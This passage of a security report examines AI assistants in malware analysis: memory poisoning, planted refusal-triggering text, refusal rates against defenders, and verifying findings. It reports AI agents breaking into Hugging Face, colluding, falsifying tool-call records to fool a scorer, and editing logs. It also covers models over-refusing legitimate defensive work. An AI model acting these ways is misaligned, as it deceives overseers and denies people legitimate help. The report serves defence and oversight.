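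The attackers in that test didn't know about the defence. Pulipaka and colleagues let their attack adapt to a prompt that warned the assistant against saving planted memories. With Kimi K2.6, an open model, the share of false memories that got through rose from 6% to 65%.

Any system that rates notes mainly by their source would also work poorly for a malware team, because nearly everything the team learns comes from an attacker. *Utility Under Attack* tested a memory search that ranked notes by their similarity to the question and subtracted a penalty for untrusted sources. Similarity could add at most 0.45 to a note's score, and the penalty was 0.245. An untrusted note could therefore almost never outrank a trusted one that was even moderately similar to the question. The paper concludes that this kind of scoring has no usable setting. In malware analysis, such a penalty would hide the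 team's own findings about its samples.

A better approach is to use a note's origin to limit what it can justify. The assistant could then use a note taken from a sample to recognise related malware, but never to justify an all-clear or a firewall change. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a check of this kind before the agent acts. The check relies on the software's own records of where a note came from, so an attacker can't get past it by changing the note's wording.

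Origin records also have to carry over when the assistant writes a new note based on an old one. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that signs each entry and records which earlier entries influenced it. The system stopped every attack in three sets of tests, but these used a predictable simulation to isolate the mechanism, so they provide little evidence of how well it can trace influence in a real model's work.

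### What an assistant loses without memory

Attackers reuse server addresses, encryption keys and pieces of code, but an assistant that remembers nothing between cases can't use these to connect today's sample with one from last spring. It also has to work out again how to unpack a kind of malware it has handled before.

Forgetting can be a security problem too. In one case that Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent detected the impersonation because his account ID hadn't changed, and it refused his requests. He then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of its earlier suspicions. It accepted him as the owner and deleted its own memory files on his instructions. An analysis assistant without memory could similarly believe a claim that a colleague had shown to be false the week before.

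Memory can also cause errors without an attacker. An assistant that reads an old report before it examines a new sample may repeat the report's conclusion, even if the two samples only look alike. If the old report was wrong, the new one may then seem to confirm it.

### Comparing the controls

| Control | What it prevents | What happens to links between cases | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Any carry-over from one case to the next | The analyst has to remember them | Repeated work and forgotten warnings |
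| Read-only memory | New notes by the assistant | It keeps those that people have entered | It goes out of date unless someone maintains it |
| Notes approved by a person | Notes that the reviewer rejects | It keeps most of them | A plausible falsehood may pass |
| Records of each note's origin | Nothing alone, but software can use them to limit a note's influence | It keeps all of them | False notes stay in memory |
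| Fresh session with selected findings | Carry-over of anything the analyst leaves out | It keeps those the analyst selects | The analyst may not know what is relevant |

Approved notes probably give most of the benefit of memory with the least risk, provided that the assistant can read the store but not write to it. This is a judgement based on how the five controls work, because no published experiment compares them in malware analysis. Most of the useful links between cases are exact values, such as a file hash, a domain name or a key. A person can check these against the evidence and ordinary software can search for them, so the assistant doesn't need to keep free-form notes of its own to find them.

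The assistant would propose a few notes in its report at the end of each case. The analyst would approve, correct or reject them, and a program outside the lab would add the approved ones to the store. Each note should include the source file's hash, the location of the evidence, the date and the name of the person who approved it. The program should fill in these details, because the assistant may be wrong about where a fact came from.

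A note must also separate observations from claims. In the invented break-in, a good note would say that a request from a certain address falsely claimed to be part of an approved test. When the intruder returns, that note helps expose the lie. A note that exempts an address from suspicion is much more dangerous. It should come only from someone authorised to grant the exemption, and the software should delete it on a fixed date.

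If the assistant proposed 50 notes per case, reviewers could start approving them without checking them, as with permission requests. A few short notes, each with its evidence beside it, are easier to judge. Attackers can also plant true but misleading details, such as another group's server address, so a match with an old case is a reason to look further rather than proof of a connection.

If a note links to text elsewhere, the reviewer must approve the text itself, and the approved text should be copied into the store without the link, because the linked page can change after approval. Shapira and colleagues describe how a researcher persuaded an agent to write a set of rules with him on a web page he could edit, and to save a link to the page in its memory file. He later added "holidays" on which the agent had to behave in unusual ways, and the agent tried to get other agents to shut down.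 It also removed people from a chat server after he added a list of banned members, and it shared the link with another agent without being asked. These were individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often such a trick would work.

The assistant can first analyse a new sample in a fresh session without old notes, so that a mistake in them doesn't shape its first verdict. Software can then search the stored notes for values found in the sample, and the analyst can pass the relevant ones to the assistant for comparison.

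### Removing a poisoned note

A team that finds a poisoned note shouldn't rely on the assistant to clean its own memory. Chen and colleagues tested 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model on 310 cases, and planted text stayed in memory in 84% of cases. When then asked to repair their memory, the agents removed or corrected the harmful text without losing any required notes in only 56% of the poisoned cases.

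Deleting the original note may also leave copies behind. When an assistant acts on a poisoned note, its record of that session can repeat the text, and the memory system may save it again. In Yang and colleagues' tests with tuned text, 37 to 63% of the later sessions that recalled the planted text got it at least partly from such copies, depending on the memory system.

Origin records are most useful at this point. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which a saved "maintenance rule" led an agent to delete its own workspace. The audit traced the deletion to the memory entry, then to the outside text that had produced that entry. Such records let a team withdraw every note that came from a hostile file, along with any later notes based on those. If the team has no origin records, it is safer to restore a copy of the memory store from before the case and add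 back later notes only after checking them. Either way, the team should reopen any case in which the assistant recalled the poisoned note, because correcting the memory doesn't correct verdicts it has already given.

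## What if the assistant refuses the material?

Hosted models sometimes refuse to analyse real attack data because it looks like a request for help with an attack. Attackers can also cause a refusal by planting text about a forbidden topic in a file.

The refusal may come from the model, whose training leads it to decline some requests, or from a *classifier*, a separate program that screens the model's input and output. A classifier can block a request or cut off an answer even when the model is able to analyse the file.

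### Blocked in the middle of an incident

After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's responders had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the material to frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face concluded that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

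The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran it on their own infrastructure to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the credentials mentioned in it inside the company.

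Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable local model vetted and ready before an incident. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing feedback with the providers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that responders can't have their tools refusing to examine malicious code, or their accounts flagged, during an active incident.

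Delangue's business depends on open models, so he stands to gain if people accept this argument. Hugging Face doesn't name the hosted models or say how many requests they blocked. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, an opinion piece, claims that the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay in its own account.

### How often do models refuse defenders?

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across frontier models. The best source of measurements is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, 34.3% of those for malware analysis and 43.8% of those for system hardening (closing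 off weak points before an attacker finds them).

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused or gave only vague advice in response to 19.5% of requests, compared with 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Outright refusals were rarer. These models date from 2024, and providers have changed their safeguards since then. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity requests with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026.

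The models refused none of the students' requests about logs, but Hugging Face did encounter refusals, probably because it submitted the attack commands themselves, while the students' questions contained little attack vocabulary. The type of task is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will refuse, so a team should test its assistant on real evidence.

Telling the model that the work was authorised didn't help. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the defending team or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the same requests without these claims, the rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of permission with attempts to trick them.

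IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* describes a Talos study of real attackers' prompts, in which most attackers simply said they had permission and the model complied. Their claims seem to have worked, whereas the students' claims made refusal more likely, perhaps because the studies covered different models and tasks. The models could not check whether either group's claims were true.

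### Why providers block these requests

An explanation of how a program hides on a computer helps both the person removing it and the person writing the next version. OpenAI admits in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its screening of cybersecurity requests, meant to prevent misuse, can also block legitimate defence. Nick Biasini of Talos told IT Brew that he finds it hard to see how providers can support legitimate testers while keeping criminals from doing the same things.

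Providers are also under political pressure. Forlini reports that the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to block distribution of two Anthropic models after someone bypassed the cyber safeguards on one of them. It also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its safeguards. A provider that relaxed its rules for everyone could therefore lose permission to distribute its model.

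David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, argues there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty. His argument is persuasive for explaining existing malware, since an attacker can already get that explanation from an open model, but less so for developing new attacks if hosted models are still better at that. Cisco Talos believes open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but gives no measurements.

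### Forbidden topics planted on purpose

In September 2026, ESET described the attack it calls GuardBreaker. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used a script in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. One comment in the script is a request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. The rest of the script downloads a program that the group uses to install more malware.

The group apparently hoped that a model would refuse when it read the comment and never reach the malicious code. In other recent attacks, the group had also checked for common analysis tools, so it plausibly expected an AI scanner too. ESET doesn't report that the comment stopped any AI scanner.

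Text that asks for a harmless verdict has to mislead the model about the code. GuardBreaker doesn't, and Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, shows that the idea can work. In June 2026, the security company JFrog found a new sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages. The file opened with text about weapons, written to make a model refuse. Cohen gave the same file to several models in the ways people normally use them:

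| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude | Blocked in every mode tested |
| Gemini | Blocked through the API, but found the malware in the chatbot |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model | Read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the hidden code |

In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model begin to describe the suspicious code before a refusal replaced the unfinished answer. The models had not been fooled, so making them better at recognising malware wouldn't have solved the problem. Cohen tested one file and doesn't say how often he repeated each test. Providers also adjust their safeguards, so the results don't rank the models reliably.

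Shai-Hulud's source code leaked on GitHub on 12 May 2026. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* reports that a GitHub user with a copy of the code displayed a different trigger on their profile, a string meant to stop Claude Code from analysing that profile.

Dataminr, a company that tracks security threats, attributes such strings to TeamPCP, the group behind the worm. But OX Security places the string beside the copied code rather than in the worm itself, and says it is too early to tell whether the account belongs to the group. Datadog Security Labs' analysis of the leaked code, *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026), does not include the string in its list of identifying text. Ordinary software can easily find a fixed string and mask it in a working copy, but a forbidden topic is harder to filter out because an attacker can word it in many ways.

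### A refusal is never a clean verdict

GuardBreaker is most dangerous when the software around the model treats a missing answer as a sign that nothing was found. A refusal, timeout or truncated answer should never count as a clean verdict. Cohen recommends sending the file to conventional analysis, a sandbox or a person instead, and ESET also advises further checks when output is missing.

The harness should record whether each analysis finished, and accept a benign verdict only from a finished analysis. Truncated answers need particular care because the part that arrives can look like a normal report. For a log, software can compare the number of entries it sent with the number of results it received.

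Even a few refusals can hide an attack. Suppose a team divides 17,000 log events into 170 batches of 100, and the model refuses five batches. The 500 missing events are probably among the most important, because the entries that most resemble an attack are the most likely to cause a refusal. Yet the final summary may seem nearly complete, since it covers 97% of the events.

Campbell and colleagues didn't test agents, but they warn that an automated agent might fail silently after a refusal and report its task as complete. A person would notice the refusal and could try something else. The harness can guard against this by keeping a case open until every part has a result.

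ESET points out that if every refusal went straight to a person, attackers could deliberately trigger human reviews to gain time. Conventional detection should run first, and a person should examine whatever it can't settle. The file should stay in quarantine in the meantime. In the Shai-Hulud sample, the signs that Cohen lists could be detected without a model. For example, the package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe code but don't run, yet it started a program during installation.

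A refusal doesn't prove that a file is malicious either, since legitimate security work also triggers refusals. As with other planted text, rerunning the analysis on a copy without comments can show whether the comments caused the refusal. A comment about weapons in an ordinary script is good reason to suspect the file.

### Narrower requests

The easiest remedy is to ask the assistant for less. An analyst can submit one function instead of the whole program, or use ordinary software to extract the addresses and times from a log before giving it to the model.

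Asking precise questions doesn't always work. AppSec Santa asked Claude Code several about a worm that targets Claude Code, such as which files the worm searches for, and got back a notice that the request violated Anthropic's policy.

Changing individual words in a request may not help much. Campbell and colleagues tested how well different features of a request predicted refusal, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Attack vocabulary and claims of permission scored 0.57, while a numerical representation of the request's overall meaning scored 0.83. The models therefore seem to react mainly to what a request is about, which an honest analyst can't change. Disguising the purpose of the work to get past a safeguard is a bad idea because the team could lose its account in the middle of an incident.

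### Vetted access

The large providers now offer models with fewer restrictions to verified defenders. Permission then depends on the provider's check of the account owner rather than on a claim in the prompt, which anyone can make. The table shows the terms in late 2026, taken from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* and Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. All three programmes cover malware analysis.

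| | Anthropic, Defense Access | OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Google, Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Selected cloud customers, government agencies and security partners |
| Models | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later versions | Fewer refusals on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.2 | Gemini models for cybersecurity |
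| Account security | Multi-factor login; from 15 December 2026, a phishing-resistant form of it and no long-lived API keys | Hardware security keys for individuals | Phishing-resistant login and records of staff use |
| Work for clients | Needs separate approval | Not allowed | Internal security teams only |

A team should apply before it needs access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, but the attackers moved through Hugging Face's systems in one weekend. Approval isn't guaranteed. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company also considers an applicant's legal environment and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

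Approved users may still have requests refused. Someone must enable OpenAI's reduced safeguards before they apply, and both OpenAI and Anthropic warn that some blocks remain. Daybreak Blue removes OpenAI's separate screening, but the model can still decline requests. In OpenAI's test of advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with normal access and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model in the stricter Daybreak Red tier, completed 95.0%. The test didn't cover malware analysis, so it doesn't show how much Daybreak Blue would help an analyst.

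Vetted access probably won't stop GuardBreaker. Anthropic's programme relaxes only the cyber safeguards, and safeguards for other subjects apply in every tier. A comment about nuclear weapons could therefore still block the analysis for a fully verified team of malware analysts.

Both programmes also raise privacy concerns. By default, Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and OpenAI's approval doesn't include an exemption from data retention. Material full of victims' passwords may be unsuitable for either programme.

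### A local model prepared in advance

A local model keeps the material inside the organisation, and no provider can block a request or close the account. But Cisco Talos says that buying the graphics processors can take months and that most security teams lack the staff to run them. Hugging Face could switch to one quickly because running open models is its business.

Renting hardware to run a chosen open model is easier, but Cisco Talos warns that dedicated capacity is often scarce and that shared services may reimpose the same restrictions. Shared services also require sending the material to another company. Relying on open models carries some political risk too. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported in July 2026 that the US administration was considering a ban on open-source models.

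The main security concern with a local model is that it may be easier to mislead, but the evidence is mixed. In Shah's test, the open model Llama 3.3 70B issued planted commands far more often than the Claude models, but so did the hosted Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In Cohen's test, the local Qwen model identified the planted text and finished the analysis, while Claude returned nothing. Neither test included GLM-5.2. Resistance seems to depend more on the model than on where it runs, although the small models that fit on modest hardware have done badly in several tests.

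Switching to a local model after a refusal is riskiest when the switch is automatic. Cisco Talos describes a gateway that detects a refusal and sends the same request to a smaller model under the team's control. This lets the analysis continue, but it also lets an attacker choose which model reads the file. One passage in the file could make the hosted model refuse, and another could lead the weaker local model to label the file harmless. A benign verdict from the local model shouldn't be enough to clear a file, and its tools should be read-only.

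Teams should test both models on their own material before an incident. Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* compared 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings for security work and treats failure rate as one of the criteria for choosing between them. In a newsletter about the test, Cisco Talos reports that higher reasoning settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked answers. It recommends running representative cases several times with the prompts and tools analysts will use, and recording how often the answer is usable. The cases should include raw attack commands and a harmless file with a planted forbidden topic, because a model that handles one may still refuse the other.

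## How should the findings be checked when the target is an AI agent?

Some checks on an assistant's findings work for every kind of target. Findings from an AI agent's transcript need further checks, because the agent may have altered the record and the assistant may run on the same model as the agent.

### Checks that work for any target

Suppose an assistant reports that a program sends stolen passwords to a certain server. The report should cite the tool output that supports this claim, and the analyst or a simple script should confirm that the output is in the harness's log, in case the assistant invented it. The analyst should also check where the server's address appears in the output, because some tools print their own developers' web addresses and an assistant can mistake one of these for part of the program being analysed.

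A genuine quotation may still support less than the assistant claims. An address among the program's text strings shows only that the program contains it. Code that collects passwords and contacts the address shows that the program could send them there, and a recording of the network traffic shows that it did. Before blocking the server or telling a customer about a theft, an analyst should confirm the claim by a second method, such as running the sample after reading its code. Running the same tool again doesn't count, because it will probably repeat any mistake.

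Claims that something is absent are harder to check. A report of "no network activity" may only mean that a tool crashed, and neither a tool failure nor a refusal ever counts as a clean result. The analyst should therefore compare the log with the list of files and tools the assistant was supposed to cover.

A tool that ran properly can also give a wrong result, and models are bad at noticing this when the error is reassuring. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, had models from four companies audit 916 pairs of C and C++ functions. Each pair had a vulnerable version that lacked a safety check and a repaired version that contained it. The models also got notes from software that analyses code without running it. Some notes falsely described the check as present in the vulnerable version, and others falsely described it as missing from the repaired one.

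The models found real vulnerabilities less often with false assurances than with accurate notes on the same parts of the code, by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. After an alarm, the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it, but they often accepted an assurance without looking.

Results improved by 18 points at first when the assurances were reworded as claims to verify, but the gain disappeared on new functions. A better method was to have the model check each note against the code in a separate call and then show it which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on 300 new pairs. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been chance. An analyst with time to check only a few statements should therefore start with the reassuring ones, and can test each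 one in its own fresh session.

Checking citations doesn't reveal what an assistant left out. Liu and Gao read one model's answers about 30 pairs of functions and found that its statements about particular parts of the code were almost always correct. Its mistakes were omissions and errors of judgement. The analyst should therefore also pick a few parts of the target at random and check whether the report covers them properly.

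### Do analysts rely on AI too much?

These checks only help if the analyst is willing to doubt the assistant. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias can lead people to miss problems that a system didn't flag and to follow its wrong advice. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

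For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. False alarms have long been the main burden of this work. As the participants hand more of it to language models, they worry more about attacks that go unnoticed because someone trusted the model. Most of them rejected using language models for core decisions such as incident analysis. However, over-reliance was one of five risks that the researchers asked everyone to discuss, and interviews can't show how often people miss attacks because they trusted a model.

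Measurements are scarcer, but *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors, while summaries that analysts wrote with a model's help took less effort and were easier to read. The results don't show how often reviewers catch such omissions and errors.

Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* that cybersecurity professionals in one study gained nothing from generative AI and didn't understand when it made errors. But judging by its title, the study was about beginners doing exercises, so it is weak evidence about experienced analysts. Raff and colleagues also cite research in which training people about the risks of AI didn't remove their automation bias.

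Changing how people work may reduce over-reliance on AI more than warning them does. Liu and Gao cite experiments in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations sometimes made over-reliance worse, but they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the task alone. An analyst could therefore write down a first impression of an alert before opening the assistant's report, and the report should put each claim next to its evidence.

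### The METR and Redwood investigation

Hugging Face's responders analysed the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's test agents from the victim's side. Three outside researchers then examined the agents' own records at OpenAI. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR published the three researchers' findings on 26 August.

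The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board, which one agent had started and about 1,200 had used. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI.

They therefore left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often directed large groups of sub-agents. To look for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts, Sol went through every transcript in sections, listed the relevant passages and rated each one from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions.

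The investigators ran 12 such searches over the full set. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. Sol's cybersecurity classifiers interfered with the work at first, so OpenAI gave the investigators access to Sol without them.

OpenAI also supplied the transcripts, so the investigators had to find out what was missing. At first they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, so checking every claim against them would still have missed the rest. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search to find nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. The investigators learned only during that visit that some agents had falsified their records.

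OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except in the places METR marks. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its editing decisions.

### What the investigators could verify

The table shows the main checks on the data. The transcripts didn't give a time for each action, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had checked the clock.

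| Check | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them | Sol found the exact tool call for 93 and a likely author for six more | Whether Sol understood the messages correctly |
| Hide about 139,000 known times and estimate each from its neighbours | The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes | Parts of a transcript with few known times (the worst error was about nine hours) |
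| Compare the times of 20 actions with OpenAI's records | Times read from the transcripts were right to within seconds, and estimated times to within minutes | Rare large errors, which 20 actions could easily miss |

Failing to trace a message to its writer doesn't prove that a transcript is missing. In an earlier round, the investigators traced only three of 15 messages about the attack, but OpenAI traced six by searching the same transcripts more thoroughly.

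These checks are useful because their results don't depend on Sol's opinion. Investigators can see whether a message appears in a tool call, and OpenAI's records are a separate source for the times. But the checks mainly test whether the data are complete and in the right order. The investigators could be much less sure why the agents acted as they did. For example, Sol classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack, but the investigators didn't have time to check those classifications in detail.

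### Errors, shared bias and deception

METR expects that Sol made errors nobody caught. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators read many messages and passages themselves, but Sol had usually chosen the passages. This kind of reading can show that a quotation is accurate, but it is unlikely to reveal something Sol overlooked.

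Sol also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, but its review made the conclusion worse. It suggested that Sol's account might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

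Role confusion is one possible explanation for Sol's leniency, since Ye and colleagues found that text in a model's own style registered more strongly as the model's own reasoning. But about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a different OpenAI model, which the company never released. Sol's leniency may therefore have another cause, such as training the two models shared or a general tendency to accept a text's description of itself.

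The investigators also had no protection against deliberate deception by Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol, and those agents had cooperated in activity they knew was out of scope. METR adds that reading about agents working together may have made the analysis agents more likely to think of colluding. The investigators noticed no lies, but they aren't confident they would have caught any.

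Better prompts led to somewhat better analysis, so they can reduce careless or overly charitable reading, but they can't be relied on to prevent deliberately misleading analysis.

These problems could affect some findings more than others. Ordinary software can count the messages on the board, and a person can check the count. The finding that agents rarely tried to avoid detection by humans depends on Sol recognising deception and reporting it honestly, including deception by other copies of Sol. METR says its searches could have missed much stronger examples.

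### When the transcript itself is false

At least 96 of the transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained falsified tool calls, where the record doesn't match what the agent did or what the tool returned. The agents did this to mislead an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would check their transcripts for cheating. METR found no reasoning that linked the tampering to human readers.

All the falsified calls the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The true number of transcripts with such calls is probably higher, because the search missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification altogether. In principle, a sufficiently skilled agent could leave no trace in the transcript. METR considers this unlikely here because it would have expected to see some attempts of intermediate skill too.

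An analyst may therefore quote the log accurately and still describe something that never happened. So the first check in this section, tying each claim to logged tool output, needs a log that the agent can't influence.

Some agents edited or deleted log files in their own environments. This didn't affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because OpenAI had recorded those by other means. But even a safely stored transcript can contain a false result if the result came from a machine the agent controlled.

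The team also needs independent records of what the agent did. The host computer can record which programs start inside the virtual machine, and the network gateway can record which addresses they contact. Both should send their records to storage that accepts new entries but no changes, using credentials the agent can't access. Software can compare the transcript with these records. If the gateway recorded a connection that no tool call explains, the analyst shouldn't trust the rest of that transcript without other evidence.

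Teams have to plan these records before an incident. Recording the time of every action takes very little work while an agent is running, but the investigators had to reconstruct the times afterwards, with an error of up to several hours in places. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and the organisations using agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools for investigators. Information about the tools can help an investigator tell a bad decision by the agent from a fault in a tool.

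The records also need copying soon after an incident. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages but can't rule it out.

### How much does a random sample prove?

Nobody can check every claim in a thousand pages of analysis, but a random sample can show how common errors are. If a share p of the claims is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen claims are all correct is about (1 − p)^n. With an error rate of 5% and 59 checks, this is

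0.95^59 ≈ 4.8%.

An analyst who checks 59 random claims and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the claims are wrong. Getting that limit below 1% would take 299 checks without an error. If the analyst found one error among the 59, the limit would rise to about 7.8%.

The same arithmetic applies to the 100 messages the investigators tried to trace. They couldn't find an author for one, so the best estimate is that agents in their transcripts wrote 99% of the messages. METR's estimate of "well over 95%" is reasonable, but the sample alone shows only that the share is above about 95.3%, with 95% confidence.

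The calculation assumes that software picks the claims at random and that the person checking them recognises every error. If the checker notices only half of the errors, 59 checks that find no errors put the upper limit on the error rate at about 10% rather than 5%. An assistant must not choose the sample, because it could pick the claims it can best support.

A low error rate is also weak evidence about any particular claim. Suppose a report contains 1,000 claims and the only false one is that the agent never had access to customers' passwords. The error rate is 0.1%, but 59 random checks have only a 5.9% chance of including that claim. For a 95% chance, the analyst would have to check 950 of the 1,000. An assistant could deliberately mislead the analyst about one important claim, tell the truth everywhere else, and pass almost any random check. Someone therefore has to check every claim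 that an important decision depends on, and use random sampling only for the rest.

The analyst also has to sample the original transcripts, because checking a sample of the report's claims can't reveal what the report leaves out. If 7% of transcripts contain a falsified tool call, a random sample of 59 has about a 99% chance of including at least one, although the reader still has to recognise it. If only one of the 1,300 transcripts contains the crucial event, a sample of that size has about a 4.5% chance of including it.

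A team can also estimate how much its assistant misses by testing it on known cases. If the assistant finds eight out of ten, the team can estimate that 96 detections mean there are about 120 cases in total. This works only if the known cases are typical, but hidden cases are probably harder to find.

### Would a different analyst help?

A model from another company would avoid the most obvious conflict, because it wouldn't be judging copies of itself. It would probably also be less inclined to treat the agents' reasoning as its own. But companies may not want to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open model run on the company's own machines avoids this problem, but if it is weaker, it could miss more in such complicated material.

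Models from different companies can also share biases. Liu and Gao found that false assurances influence a model more than false alarms do, and this pattern held on average across seven new models from four companies. An analyst model from a different company might therefore accept an agent's innocent explanation just as readily.

Using several models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Two models that each miss 10% of the deceptive passages will both miss only 1% of them if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they always miss the same ones. The models should work separately, because a model that sees another's reassuring conclusion may accept it. Software can then compare their answers and send the disagreements to a person, along with a random sample of the passages they agreed on.

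More human reading would help most with the problems the models share. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors and judged better how certain the findings were. It also says that, without AI, a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available.

If the average transcript had two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, reading one at 250 words a minute would take about 100 hours. Reading all 1,300 would take about 130,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work.

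This is a good argument for letting AI do the first reading, but not for relying on one model for nearly everything. Another model could have repeated the most important searches, and a few more weeks would have allowed much more human reading. In 200 hours, a person could read only two complete transcripts of this length, or 800 passages at 15 minutes each. Most of that time should go to the evidence behind the main conclusions, read with its full surrounding context. Some should go to passages that software picks at random, because otherwise people will again see mostly what the assistant chose.
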